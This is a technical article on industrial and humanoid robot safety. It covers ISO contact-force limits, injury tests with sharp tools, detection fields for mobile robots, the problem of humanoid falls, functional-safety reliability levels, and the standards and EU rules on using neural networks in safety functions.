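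In the formula, v is the speed of the robot relative to the person. If someone swings a hand at 2 m/s into a robot that has stopped and locked its brakes, the model predicts a force of more than 400 N. Limiting the robot's speed therefore protects people only if they aren't moving quickly toward the robot themselves.

### How heavy the arm feels

Half the moving mass is a crude estimate, because the mass that a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. An arm with bent joints gives way when something pushes its tip. If the arm is almost straight, a push along its length meets much more resistance. Kirschner and colleagues give the more accurate formula:

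m = 1 / (uᵀ Λ⁻¹ u)

Here u is the direction of impact, and the matrix Λ⁻¹ describes how much the contact point accelerates per unit of force in each direction at the arm's current joint angles.

The standard's estimate is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than necessary but not more dangerous. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) finds the estimate conservative in most cases, and the standard's treatment of the collision as fully inelastic highly conservative. The nearly straight arm is the worrying case, and under ISO/TS 15066, integrators should avoid contact in such postures.

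A robot arm's effective mass depends heavily on its posture. A Franka Emika arm, a lightweight robot common in research, typically has an effective mass of 3 to 6 kg, but researchers found a posture that reduced it to 1.5 kg for one task. For a clamped hand, the formula gives a speed limit of 0.42 m/s at 6 kg and 0.83 m/s at 1.5 kg. In a free impact, the robot's mass hardly matters because the hand is light. Reducing the robot's mass from 12 kg to 6 kg raises the limit only from 1.35 m/s to 1.38 m/s.

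Kirschner and colleagues also tested what happens when integrators apply the model to a clamped hand. They calculated permitted speeds for four commercial arms under the competing readings, then drove the arms into a force gauge. They concluded that the specification could lead people to misapply it. They also found reliable manufacturer's data on joint masses, which the model needs as an input, for only one of the four arms.

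### Sharp objects

The force and energy limits assume a blunt surface, and ISO/TS 15066 tells integrators to avoid contact with sharp ones. That is hard when the job involves screwdrivers, circuit boards or sheet metal.

In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) studied what such objects do to a clamped finger. They used the small rear claws of pigs' feet in place of fingers, and chicken drumsticks for comparison. A rig dropped masses of 0.5 to 8 kg, tipped with an aluminium wedge, a pointed corner or the edge of a thin sheet, at 0.2 to 2 m/s. The team made 351 impacts on pig claws and 117 on drumsticks, and dissected the specimens to look for deeper injuries.

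The pointed corner cut pig skin at an average of 496 N and chicken skin at 78 N. The pig results had a spread of ±391 N, so some cuts probably occurred well below the 280 N hand limit. Skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 mm thick, compared with 0.6 to 1.5 mm for chicken skin and 1 to 6 mm for pig skin. Heat treatment at slaughter also toughens pig skin. The force needed to cut a person probably lies between the two averages, so a robot that stays within the hand limit could still cut someone with a pointed object.

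Slow movement did prevent cuts in a small follow-up test. A robot drove a screwdriver at 0.1 m/s and a circuit board at 0.2 m/s into pig claws against a wooden wall. The screwdriver hit the bone 16 times and the board hit it 13 times, leaving dents but no open wounds.

Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied free impacts in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* by colliding two pendulums. One carried part of a pig's foot and had roughly the effective mass of a human forearm or whole arm. The other represented a robot of 3 to 9 kg. The 720 impacts, at up to 2 m/s, caused 333 skin cuts and 19 injuries to tendon or bone. At 0.5 m/s or less, only the pointed corner cut the skin, and only at the whole-arm mass, in 16.7% of impacts.

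A free impact is clearly safer than a clamped one, but the size of the difference is uncertain. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cites this study for the claim that serious skin injuries needed 5 to 20 times the impact speed when the contact was free. The study itself reports only that the masses and speeds that caused injury were "more than double" those in the clamped tests. The framework's own energy limits for the hand imply a factor of roughly three to six in speed for a robot of the same mass. The claim of 5 to 20 times therefore needs better support.

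In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested 1,080 more impacts, all glancing. They found open or deeper injuries in 11% of the half made at 45 degrees and 19% of the half made at 70 degrees. Glancing blows took more than twice as much energy to cause injury as the earlier head-on impacts, so limits based on head-on impacts should cover them, at least for hands. But the team's thresholds are 5th percentiles, so a few injuries happened at lower energies. The pointed corner caused some cuts even at the gentlest settings, and the researchers say its threshold needs more tests.

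*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* adopts limits that let a wedge deliver 2.0 J to a hand in a free impact, but a blunt object only 0.49 J. The wedge limit is oddly the higher one because it comes from wounds in pig skin, while the blunt limit comes from ISO's pain-based values. Dead tissue can't feel pain and doesn't reliably show bruises, so a robot could stay within the wedge limit and still hurt someone more than ISO allows.

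### Measuring the force in a real cell

The model only estimates the force, so the integrator has to measure it in the finished installation. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) explains that body regions differ in stiffness because they contain different amounts of skin, muscle, fat and bone. The force gauge therefore needs a spring and padding that imitate the body region being tested.

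COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021), a protocol from a European project, covers clamping. The integrator works out where the robot could trap someone, mounts the gauge there and runs the robot into it. The gauge records the force over time, and its software compares the force in the first half second with the limit for a brief impact and the force after that with the limit for a sustained press. If the force exceeds either limit, the integrator slows the robot or changes its path and tests again. Kirschner and colleagues complain that this takes costly equipment and stops production for a long time whenever the application changes.

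*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* reports a test of SARA shield, a filter that limits the energy of a robot arm. The arm collided with a gauge 100 times, five for each combination of four tool shapes and five body regions. Every measured force stayed within its limit. The researchers entered the position of the body part by hand, so the test covered force control but not the detection of people.

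### The case for the limits, and where a learned policy escapes it

Defenders of the standard can answer much of this criticism. Nelson Shea told Control Design, in *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, that the table gives conservative values for the threshold of pain. Since people usually feel pain from a blunt contact before it injures them, a modest error in the model should cause discomfort rather than injury. The high estimate of the robot's mass often adds to this margin. The standard also never presented its limits for blunt contact as protection against blades, and it leaves the choice of tool to the risk assessment of the whole application. An American technical report, summarised by StandICT.eu, warns that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box".

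Force limits work well for a robot that repeats a known task. The integrator can list the places where the arm might trap a hand, measure the force at each one and keep sharp objects away from them. The safety margins also hold for blunt contact, but not for the pointed objects in the Munich tests.

With a learned policy, the integrator can't complete the list of contacts to measure. The policy may take a new path past a shelf and create an unmeasured place where a hand could be trapped. It may reach the same spot with a straighter arm, which increases the effective mass. It may also pick up a different object. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* sets an energy limit of 0.02 J for a clamped hand and a pointed corner, compared with 0.49 J for a blunt object. For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, swapping a foam block for a pointed tool would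 lower the safe speed from about 0.5 m/s to 0.1 m/s, so a speed that was safe when measured with the foam block could be unsafe with the tool.

One solution is to assume the worst case for every contact. If the effective mass never exceeds 6 kg and every contact might clamp a hand against a point, the 0.02 J limit allows about 0.08 m/s whatever the policy does. Few factories would accept such a slow robot. An integrator can raise the speed by fitting a blunt gripper, keeping pointed objects out of reach and blocking postures that give the arm a high effective mass. But the integrator can't rely on the policy to follow these restrictions and must build them into the cell or a separate controller.

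## Mobile robots and robots that must balance

A mobile robot has to carry most of its safeguards with it as it moves through corridors and loading bays, past people who may not know it is coming. Its stopping distance depends on its speed, its load and the floor.

### Detection fields on driverless trucks

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which move pallets and carts around factories and warehouses. A typical truck has a laser scanner near the floor that monitors a detection field, an area in the direction of travel. When something enters the field, a safety function brakes the truck. The field must be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance, so a faster truck needs a longer field. The scanner stores several fields, and the safety controller selects one according to the truck's measured speed and steering angle.

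Testers use two cylinders to check that the truck detects people. One, 200 mm thick and 600 mm long, lies across the truck's path like a person on the floor. The other, 70 mm thick and 400 mm high, stands upright like a leg. A horizontal scanner beam must pass less than 200 mm above the floor to hit the lying cylinder, so the scanner can't detect someone's upper body leaning into the path of a raised load.

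Suppose a truck takes 0.3 seconds to react, brakes at 1 m/s² and needs an allowance of 0.2 m for measurement error and worn brakes. These are illustrative values, not figures from the standard. The field lengths, in metres, are then:

| Truck speed | Travel while reacting | Braking distance | Allowance | Field length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 1 m/s | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
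| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 1.78 |
| 2 m/s | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |

If a heavy load or a wet floor reduces the braking to 0.8 m/s², the field at 2 m/s has to grow to 3.3 m.

Unlike the distance formula for arms, this calculation treats the person as standing still. If someone walking towards the truck at 1.6 m/s enters the 2.8 m field while the truck is moving at 2 m/s, the two meet about 0.8 seconds later, when the truck is still moving at about 1.5 m/s. To stop before reaching a person who keeps walking, the truck would need a field of about 6.5 m. The 2.8 m field is therefore enough only if people notice the truck and stop, so it covers a much smaller set of human movements (M in the specification) than the rule for arms does.

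### Narrow gaps and marked zones

In a narrow aisle, racks and walls fall inside a long detection field and stop the truck. The truck can slow down so that a shorter field is enough, or switch off part of its detection, but then it could crush someone against a rack. Force limits are little help here, because a 1,000 kg truck moving at only 0.3 m/s has 45 J of energy, compared with the 1.6 J that ISO's final draft for robot arms allows for the chest.

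ISO 3691-4 therefore links the truck's behaviour to the space people have to get out of its way. A normal operating zone must have at least 0.5 m of clearance on each side of the truck's path, up to a height of 2.1 m. Where there is less clearance, the company must mark an operating hazard zone. A truck that switches off its detection there, for example to dock at a conveyor, must travel at 0.3 m/s or less. The standard also describes restricted zones, which only authorised people may enter, and confined zones, which have guards around them.

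The zones make the building part of the safety system. A pallet left in the 0.5 m gap blocks the escape route, even if the truck and its scanner are working correctly.

The detection fields, like the speed limit for arms, would still work if a learned policy chose the truck's route, provided the truck kept to the same speeds and zones. This arrangement relies on the truck being safe once it has stopped.

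### Arms on wheels, and machines between documents

When a robot drives and reaches in the same direction, the speeds of its base and arm add. If the base drives at 1 m/s while the arm reaches forward at 1 m/s, the gripper approaches a person at 2 m/s. With the values from the worked example for a fixed arm, this increases the required distance from 1.48 m to 2.87 m. The true distance would probably be longer, since a mobile base usually can't brake as hard as an arm. One simple solution is to keep the base still while the arm works and fold the arm while the base drives.

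The American standard for such machines is ANSI/A3 R15.08. Its first part is for manufacturers and its second part is for integrators. The standard distinguishes a mobile platform on its own (type A), a platform with an attachment such as a conveyor (type B) and a platform with a robot arm (type C).

ISO is still drafting its equivalent, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* (project 92460), which will become ISO 26058-1. The project began in October 2025, according to its entry at DIN, the German standards institute. By June 2026 it was a working draft whose comment period had closed. The draft covers mobile robots in workplaces that the public can't freely enter, and a second part on integration will follow.

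Which document applies depends on what the robot is, where it works and sometimes who is steering it:

| Machine | Main safety document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
| Other industrial mobile robot that stays upright without power | ISO 26058-1; R15.08 in the United States | Working draft; published |
| Arm on a mobile base | ISO 10218 for the arm, a separate document for the base | Published for the arm |
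| Industrial robot that must balance | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |
| Balancing robot that a person steers at all times | Outside ISO 25785-1 | – |
| Robot in a home or shop | ISO 13482 | Published |

Balancing robots had no safety document of their own until 2025, although companies were already using them. The proposal for ISO 25785-1, which the British trade association MTA published for comment that spring, explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

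### Why a balancing robot can't simply switch off

Engineers classify stops by whether and when they cut power. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a halt under power, then cuts it. A category 2 stop halts the machine and leaves the power on.

A fixed arm typically has spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails, so both a deliberate stop and a broken cable leave it still. A two-legged robot must constantly move its joints and feet to stay upright, so it falls when a category 0 stop ends those movements.

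The two-legged Digit 5, which the Oregon company Agility Robotics announced in September 2026, gives an idea of how bad a fall could be. It weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. As a rough model, treat it as a uniform rigid rod of length L that tips over about its feet. The angle θ between the rod and the vertical then changes according to:

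θ″ = (3g/2L) sin θ

Here θ″ is the angular acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A rod of Digit's height that starts at rest, leaning by 5 degrees, hits the floor after about 1.3 seconds, with its top end moving at √(3gL), or 7.3 m/s. The fall releases about 1,150 J, roughly 700 times the limit for the chest. A person in the way wouldn't absorb all of that energy, and a real robot might buckle at the knees and land closer to its feet, but no plausible correction brings the fall near the contact limits.

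Slowing the robot down hardly changes this result, because nearly all the energy comes from its weight and height. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, its forward motion adds only about 65 J.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added an external safety controller to the third generation of its humanoid robot Digit, which until then had only a remote emergency stop. If communication with that controller failed, the robot fell, which created a new hazard. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that after somebody presses the emergency stop, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling.

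A category 1 stop solves the problem of a lost signal, but it depends on many more components. The battery, motors, balance sensors and leg-control software all have to work until the robot is stable. If one of them caused the emergency, the controlled stop may not be available.

Brakes can stop an arm or a truck whatever its learned policy does. But if a neural network keeps a humanoid balanced, the robot needs that network, or a separate and well-tested balance controller, to carry out the stop. Somebody has to show that whichever controller is used can bring the robot to rest from every posture in which it might receive the command, including halfway through a step with a load in its hands.

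### Sitting, wheels and distance

Engineers can give the robot a resting position that needs no power, such as sitting or kneeling on a base wide enough to keep it from toppling when it switches off. Digit 5 can stop or sit down when it detects people nearby, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

Sitting takes time, though. Suppose a robot walking at 1 m/s needs 0.3 seconds to react, one second to halt and two more seconds to sit (these times are assumed, and Agility's own would have to be measured). The robot travels 0.8 m before it halts. In the full 3.3 seconds, a person walking towards it covers 5.3 m, so the robot has to begin stopping when the person is at least 6.1 m away. If standing upright counts as stopped, 2.9 m is enough. A standard for these robots therefore has to settle whether a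 robot standing still with its balance controller running is in a safe state. Treating it as safe makes the robot far more useful, but a fault could still make it fall on someone.

A humanoid upper body on a wide wheeled base avoids much of the difficulty, because it stays upright without power and ordinary brakes can stop it. A robot that balances on two wheels still has the same balance problem as one with legs. The wide base also can't use stairs or cross some uneven ground. Claims Journal describes humanoids with legs as less predictable near people and a bigger safety risk than similar machines on wheels.

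A wheeled base can still tip over if it brakes too hard. If the robot's centre of mass is at height h and a horizontal distance b behind the front wheels, it starts to tip forward when its deceleration exceeds gb/h. For b = 0.3 m and h = 0.9 m, the limit is 3.3 m/s². Lifting a load that raises the centre of mass to 1.3 m reduces the limit to 2.3 m/s². The controller has to keep deceleration within that limit during an emergency stop, and a lower deceleration requires a longer detection field.

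Companies can also keep people out of the area where the robot might fall. Agility has done this so far by putting physical barriers around each deployed Digit. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that this can't work for 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres.

Without barriers, the robot has to keep that distance itself. Digit 5 can reach 2.2 m high, so 2.2 m is a reasonable first guess at how far its hands could land from its feet. Someone walking towards the robot covers another 2.1 m during the 1.3 seconds of the fall. Because the robot can't stop a fall once it has lost control, it would need a clearance of about 4.3 m at all times to protect that person if it suddenly lost its balance. A smaller clearance is defensible only if such falls are very rare or people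 have time to get out of the way.

Slowing near people shortens the robot's stopping distance, gives people more time to react and probably makes stumbles less likely. But it can't replace the clearance, because a motionless robot can fall too.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

ISO is addressing these problems in ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". The term includes robots with two or four legs and robots that balance on wheels, with any number of arms. Carole Franklin of A3 told ZDNet Korea that the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee grouped robots by how they stay upright rather than by shape.

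The scope excludes homes and other non-industrial places. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, such as a humanoid that a person always steers remotely. A humanoid that sometimes walks by itself appears to be covered.

By June 2026 the text had reached stage 30.20, the start of consultation on a committee draft. The committee still has to agree on the draft before the wider ISO membership comments and votes. DIN also lists a parallel European project, which began in January 2026 and could eventually give makers who follow the standard a presumption of conformity in the EU.

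The working group has more than 120 experts from 17 countries, according to Franklin. It met in Boston in July 2025, Barcelona in October 2025 and Seoul in early 2026. ISO approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule, which Franklin called fast for a standard. That schedule puts publication at around May 2028.

Novanta, a component supplier that belongs to the group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts debate the wording for several days at each meeting. They aim to define safety outcomes and let each manufacturer decide how to achieve them. This allows new control methods, including learned ones, but makes the evidence harder to judge. An inspector can check a prescribed brake much more easily than a claim that the robot will sit down safely from any posture.

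Companies that sell humanoids are helping to write the rules. Agility says it contributes to and leads projects in the ISO group and in the American group preparing TR R15.108, a technical report on the same kind of robot. These companies have much of the practical experience the drafters need, but they also have an interest in requirements their products can meet.

Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating the robot into a workplace, which will have to address matters such as floor layout and people nearby. Academic research has also been slow to adapt the main safety standards, according to *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), which reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, including falls.

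China is developing its own standards for humanoid robots. Early in 2026, a technical committee under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented a six-part national framework, with one part on safety and ethics, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian report based on Chinese state media. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August the ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028 and invited comments until 23 September. The proposal includes safety governance, but also terminology, interfaces and ways of grading what a humanoid can do, so the number of standards is a poor measure of how strictly China will regulate falls or collisions.

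### What makers of fenceless humanoids have shown

Agility expects to give some customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and offer it generally by the end of that year. The robot would go on sale several months before the ISO standard is due. Until the standard is published, the company has to base its safety case on general machinery standards, its own risk assessment and whatever guidance is available.

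The company defines "cooperative safety" as sharing a space with people at a safe distance without relying on barriers. This is closer to speed and separation monitoring than to power and force limiting. Headlines about a robot that works "beside people" can easily suggest closer contact than this definition describes.

Digit 5 uses sensors and AI to detect people, and signals with lights and sounds before it moves. A separate safety controller triggers the response when someone comes too close. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes other equipment from FORT Robotics, including a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot and systems that give the robot information its own sensors can't. External sensors could detect someone hidden from the robot behind a shelf. A pendant helps only if the supervisor notices the danger in time,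 and a fall may last little more than a second.

Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours and that the company has nine current customer sites. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit had moved more than 300,000 orders at the logistics company GXO. But earlier models worked behind barriers, so this record is evidence about reliability and provides little evidence of how Digit 5 behaves when somebody walks up to it.

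Independent checks have also been narrower than the new claim. Agility Robotics' product page *beyond the hype* says Digit received approval from a nationally recognised testing laboratory on a customer's production line, and lists ISO 10218 and R15.08 among the standards the company designed it to meet. Approval of an earlier Digit at one site doesn't establish that Digit 5 can work without a fence at another. The CE mark that Agility expects for Digit 5 wouldn't establish this by itself either, because for most machinery it is the maker's own declaration of conformity.

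NVIDIA, which supplies the computer and software for Digit's person-detection system, has a laboratory that inspects AI systems in robots. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the laboratory as competent and impartial, but this does not certify Digit. An inspection by a laboratory with no stake in the components would also be more persuasive than one by NVIDIA's.

Boston Dynamics and the humanoid maker 1X have plans similar to Agility's, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. He expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, before the standards are ready. He argues that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do under ideal conditions, but not how it handles rare, ambiguous situations. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit told him that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving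 car companies in building systems that learn from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in that claim, but Koetsier's point about demonstrations is valid without it.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

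Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He had prepared a safety plan to present to two prospective investors, and claims the company "gutted" it the same month it closed a large investment round. He is seeking damages and a jury trial.

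Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance, that his allegations are false, and that it will discredit them in court. The two reports cover the opening of the case, before any court had tested either account, and no ruling or settlement has become widely known since. If the case reaches trial, the company's test records and internal safety plans could become evidence, and outsiders would learn more about the robots from them than they have from either side's statements.

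## How reliable the stopping system must be, and whether AI may be part of it

The distance and force rules protect people only while the equipment that enforces them works. A scanner can lose its signal, a switch can jam closed and a safety controller can crash. Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with such failures. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems and other protective measures working correctly. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's counterpart for electrical technology.)

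### Performance levels

ISO 13849, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades each safety function from a to e. Each performance level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
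| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A failure is classed as dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act when needed. It can injure someone only if a person comes close before the fault is found. A fault that stops the robot for no reason is classed as safe, even if it disrupts production.

These rates are tiny for one robot, but failures add up across a large fleet. If 1,000 robots each run for 2,000 hours a year, a function at the weak end of level d fails dangerously about twice a year across the fleet, and one at the strong end about once in five years.

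ISO 13849 also includes a method for choosing the level, based on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they can get out of the way. A risk of lasting injury with frequent exposure calls for level d if people can usually avoid the danger, and level e if they can't. A risk of bruising from rare, easily avoided contact calls for only level a.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made level d, with a two-channel structure, the default for a robot's safety functions. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), the new edition ties functional safety requirements to the robot's class. For Class II robots, which include nearly every industrial arm, level d remains the usual benchmark for functions that protect people from the moving arm, such as the protective stop and the monitoring of speed and standstill.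 Class I robots can use a lower level because they are too light, slow and weak to do much harm. The required level also depends on the function. ISO 13850 requires at least level c for the emergency-stop button, which someone presses after noticing a problem.

### Two channels and self-checks

Engineers usually reach level d with two ordinary channels rather than one extremely reliable part. Either channel can stop the machine, and the system checks itself for faults. In ISO 13849's category 3, the structure that ISO 10218 named in 2011, no single fault may disable the safety function.

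A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose each channel fails dangerously 3 times in a million hours, which on its own would put it on the border between levels b and c. The self-checks find nine faults in ten and stop the machine. The tenth stays hidden, possibly for the machine's whole service life of 20 years, or about 175,000 hours, and the safety function is lost if the other channel then fails as well. On average this happens at a rate of:

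0.1 × (3 × 10⁻⁶)² × 175,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

Some faults disable both channels at once, for example when a voltage surge or an overheated cabinet destroys both circuits. If 2% of faults are of this kind, they add 0.02 × 3 × 10⁻⁶ = 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within level d.

If the self-checks detected 99% of faults instead of 90%, the first term would shrink to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and the total would reach level e. Most of the remaining risk would then come from faults shared by both channels, which adding a second channel does not protect against.

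### From the scanner to the brake

When someone steps into the protective field of a laser scanner next to a fixed arm, the scanner detects an object on successive sweeps and switches off two output signals, which stops the robot. Each output carries 24 volts while the field is clear, so a cut cable stops the robot too. At regular intervals, the scanner also interrupts each output for a fraction of a millisecond to check that it can still switch that output off.

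A safety controller reads the two signals through separate inputs. Two processors run the same short program and compare their results. If only one signal drops, the controller still stops the robot and prevents a restart until somebody repairs the fault.

The stop command then travels over two lines to the robot's own safety controller. For a category 1 stop, the ordinary motion controller brakes the arm while the safety controller monitors the joint sensors. If the arm doesn't slow enough, the safety controller cuts the motor power at once. Otherwise it cuts the power when the arm has stopped. It also cuts the current that holds the brakes open, so springs close them.

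The level applies to this whole chain, so the integrator adds up the failure rates of its parts. With illustrative rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the scanner, 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the first controller and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the robot's stop function, the total is 3 × 10⁻⁷, which meets level d. A chain can reach only level c even if each of its parts meets level d. For example, three parts with rates of 4 × 10⁻⁷ each add up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

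### Why the task program may be wrong

The task program is not part of that sum because the scanner, safety controllers, power switches and brakes can stop the arm whatever movement the program commands. If a technician types a speed of 2 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, the safety controller stops the arm when its speed passes the configured limit.

The central design principle of robot safety is to certify a small, simple part of the machine and give it the power to overrule everything else. The rest can then be complicated, change often and contain mistakes. For example, a factory can rewrite a task program without recertifying the stopping system, provided the new task doesn't create hazards that the existing safeguards don't cover.

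If a learned policy, such as a vision-language-action model, replaces the robot's taught path, the failure rate of the protective stop stays the same.

The separation has limits, though. A safety controller can check speed, position and distance, but it usually can't detect whether the gripper is holding a sponge or a knife. It also can't prevent the policy from dropping a heavy part on someone's foot. And a learned controller that keeps a humanoid upright during a stop is part of the safety function, even if its designers didn't intend it to be.

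### Why a neural network fits badly

Many companies want to use a neural network inside the safety function too, mainly to recognise people. A camera with a good network can tell a person from a trolley and locate each hand, whereas a laser scanner near the floor detects only that something is there.

Failure rates describe random faults, such as a worn relay or a broken solder joint. A neural network is software, which doesn't wear out, so its mistakes are systematic. ISO/IEC define a systematic failure as one with a fixed cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the way people use the product. If a network fails to recognise a kneeling person in a dark coat against a dark machine, it will probably fail again when the same scene recurs.

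The hourly rate of this failure depends on how often someone kneels there in a dark coat. That might happen daily in one factory and never in another, so the same network could have very different failure rates. A relay's failure rate also depends on how people use it. The manufacturer can list the relevant conditions, such as load, temperature and number of switching cycles, but nobody has such a list for a camera image.

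Two channels don't help much either. Two copies of one network that receive the same image make the same mistake, so the share of common faults rises from 2% to 100%. Separately trained networks will make some different mistakes, but they may share many of the rare ones if their developers used similar training images. The calculation above is only as accurate as its figure for shared faults.

Conventional safety software has systematic faults too, and engineers have dealt with them for decades. They write down what the software must do, translate each requirement into code, have other people review the code, and test each requirement. An auditor can take a requirement such as "if either input is off, switch off the motor power" and find the lines of code that implement it.

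Developers tell a neural network what they want mainly through examples. To specify "detect every person", they use a set of images in which someone has marked the people. If the set includes no kneeling people, the specification doesn't cover them, and the gap is hard to point to because the requirements were never written down. ISO/IEC warn that a model is incorrect if its training data leave out important cases, and that further training on common cases can make it fit rare but real cases less well.

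Reviewing the code doesn't fill this gap. An auditor can check the short program that runs a network, but that program mostly multiplies and adds millions of learned numbers. No single number represents a kneeling person, so an auditor who reads them one by one learns almost nothing about what the network will miss.

Supporters of learned safety functions reasonably reply that reviews and tests don't prove conventional software is free of faults either. Assessors accept such software because experience has shown that a disciplined process keeps faults rare. A comparable process for networks, covering how developers collect data, measure errors and control changes, might eventually earn the same trust. But the process standards for conventional software came after long experience of which habits prevent faults, and engineers have much less of that experience with networks.

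Some learned functions are also much easier to justify than others. Suppose a small network estimates an arm's braking distance from its speed and load. It has two inputs, engineers know the physics, and they can compare its output with measurements over the whole range. ISO/IEC likewise say that compatibility with functional safety is easier to show when a known scientific relationship connects input and output. A network that detects people in images is harder to justify because no such relationship connects pixels to the presence of a person.

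### What the documents on AI allow

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements, and nobody can certify a product to it. It neither bans AI from safety functions nor approves any particular use. TR 5469 states that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

The report sorts technology into three classes. Developers can build and check class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards aren't enough, but developers can identify other methods that would supply the missing evidence. For class III, no adequate methods are known.

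It then sorts uses of AI by how closely the AI is involved in safety. At level A, the AI is part of the safety function while the machine runs. At level B, it helps engineers develop the safety function. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly, and at level D, engineers have separated the two well enough that it cannot. A network that detects people for a protective stop is at level A. A learned policy behind an independent safety controller is at level C or D, where safety depends far less on the AI.

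The report's successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of three technical specifications with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project on 6 May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The series covers the same ground as the report. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 lists AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI. Robot makers already use the last of these. BSI also describes general material on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, and specific detail on machine learning.

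Part 1 matters most because it would give an assessor requirements to check a learned safety function against. The assessor would still have to judge whether those requirements are met, for example whether the data collected are representative.

### The EU rules from January 2027

From 20 January 2027, European Union law will treat learned safety functions more strictly than conventional ones. On that date, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the machinery directive of 2006.

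Annex I lists products that need stricter assessment before sale. Part A includes safety components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The next entry covers machinery containing such systems, but "in respect only of those systems". An independent body must assess everything in Part A, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*.

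Part B lists conventional devices for detecting people and the logic units that process safety signals. Makers of these products can assess them themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, but makers of learned person detectors do not have that option.

The European Union justifies the stricter treatment in the law's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its purpose, by citing the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of these systems. If a robot maker buys a learned safety component that has already passed independent assessment, building it into a robot does not by itself require another assessment.

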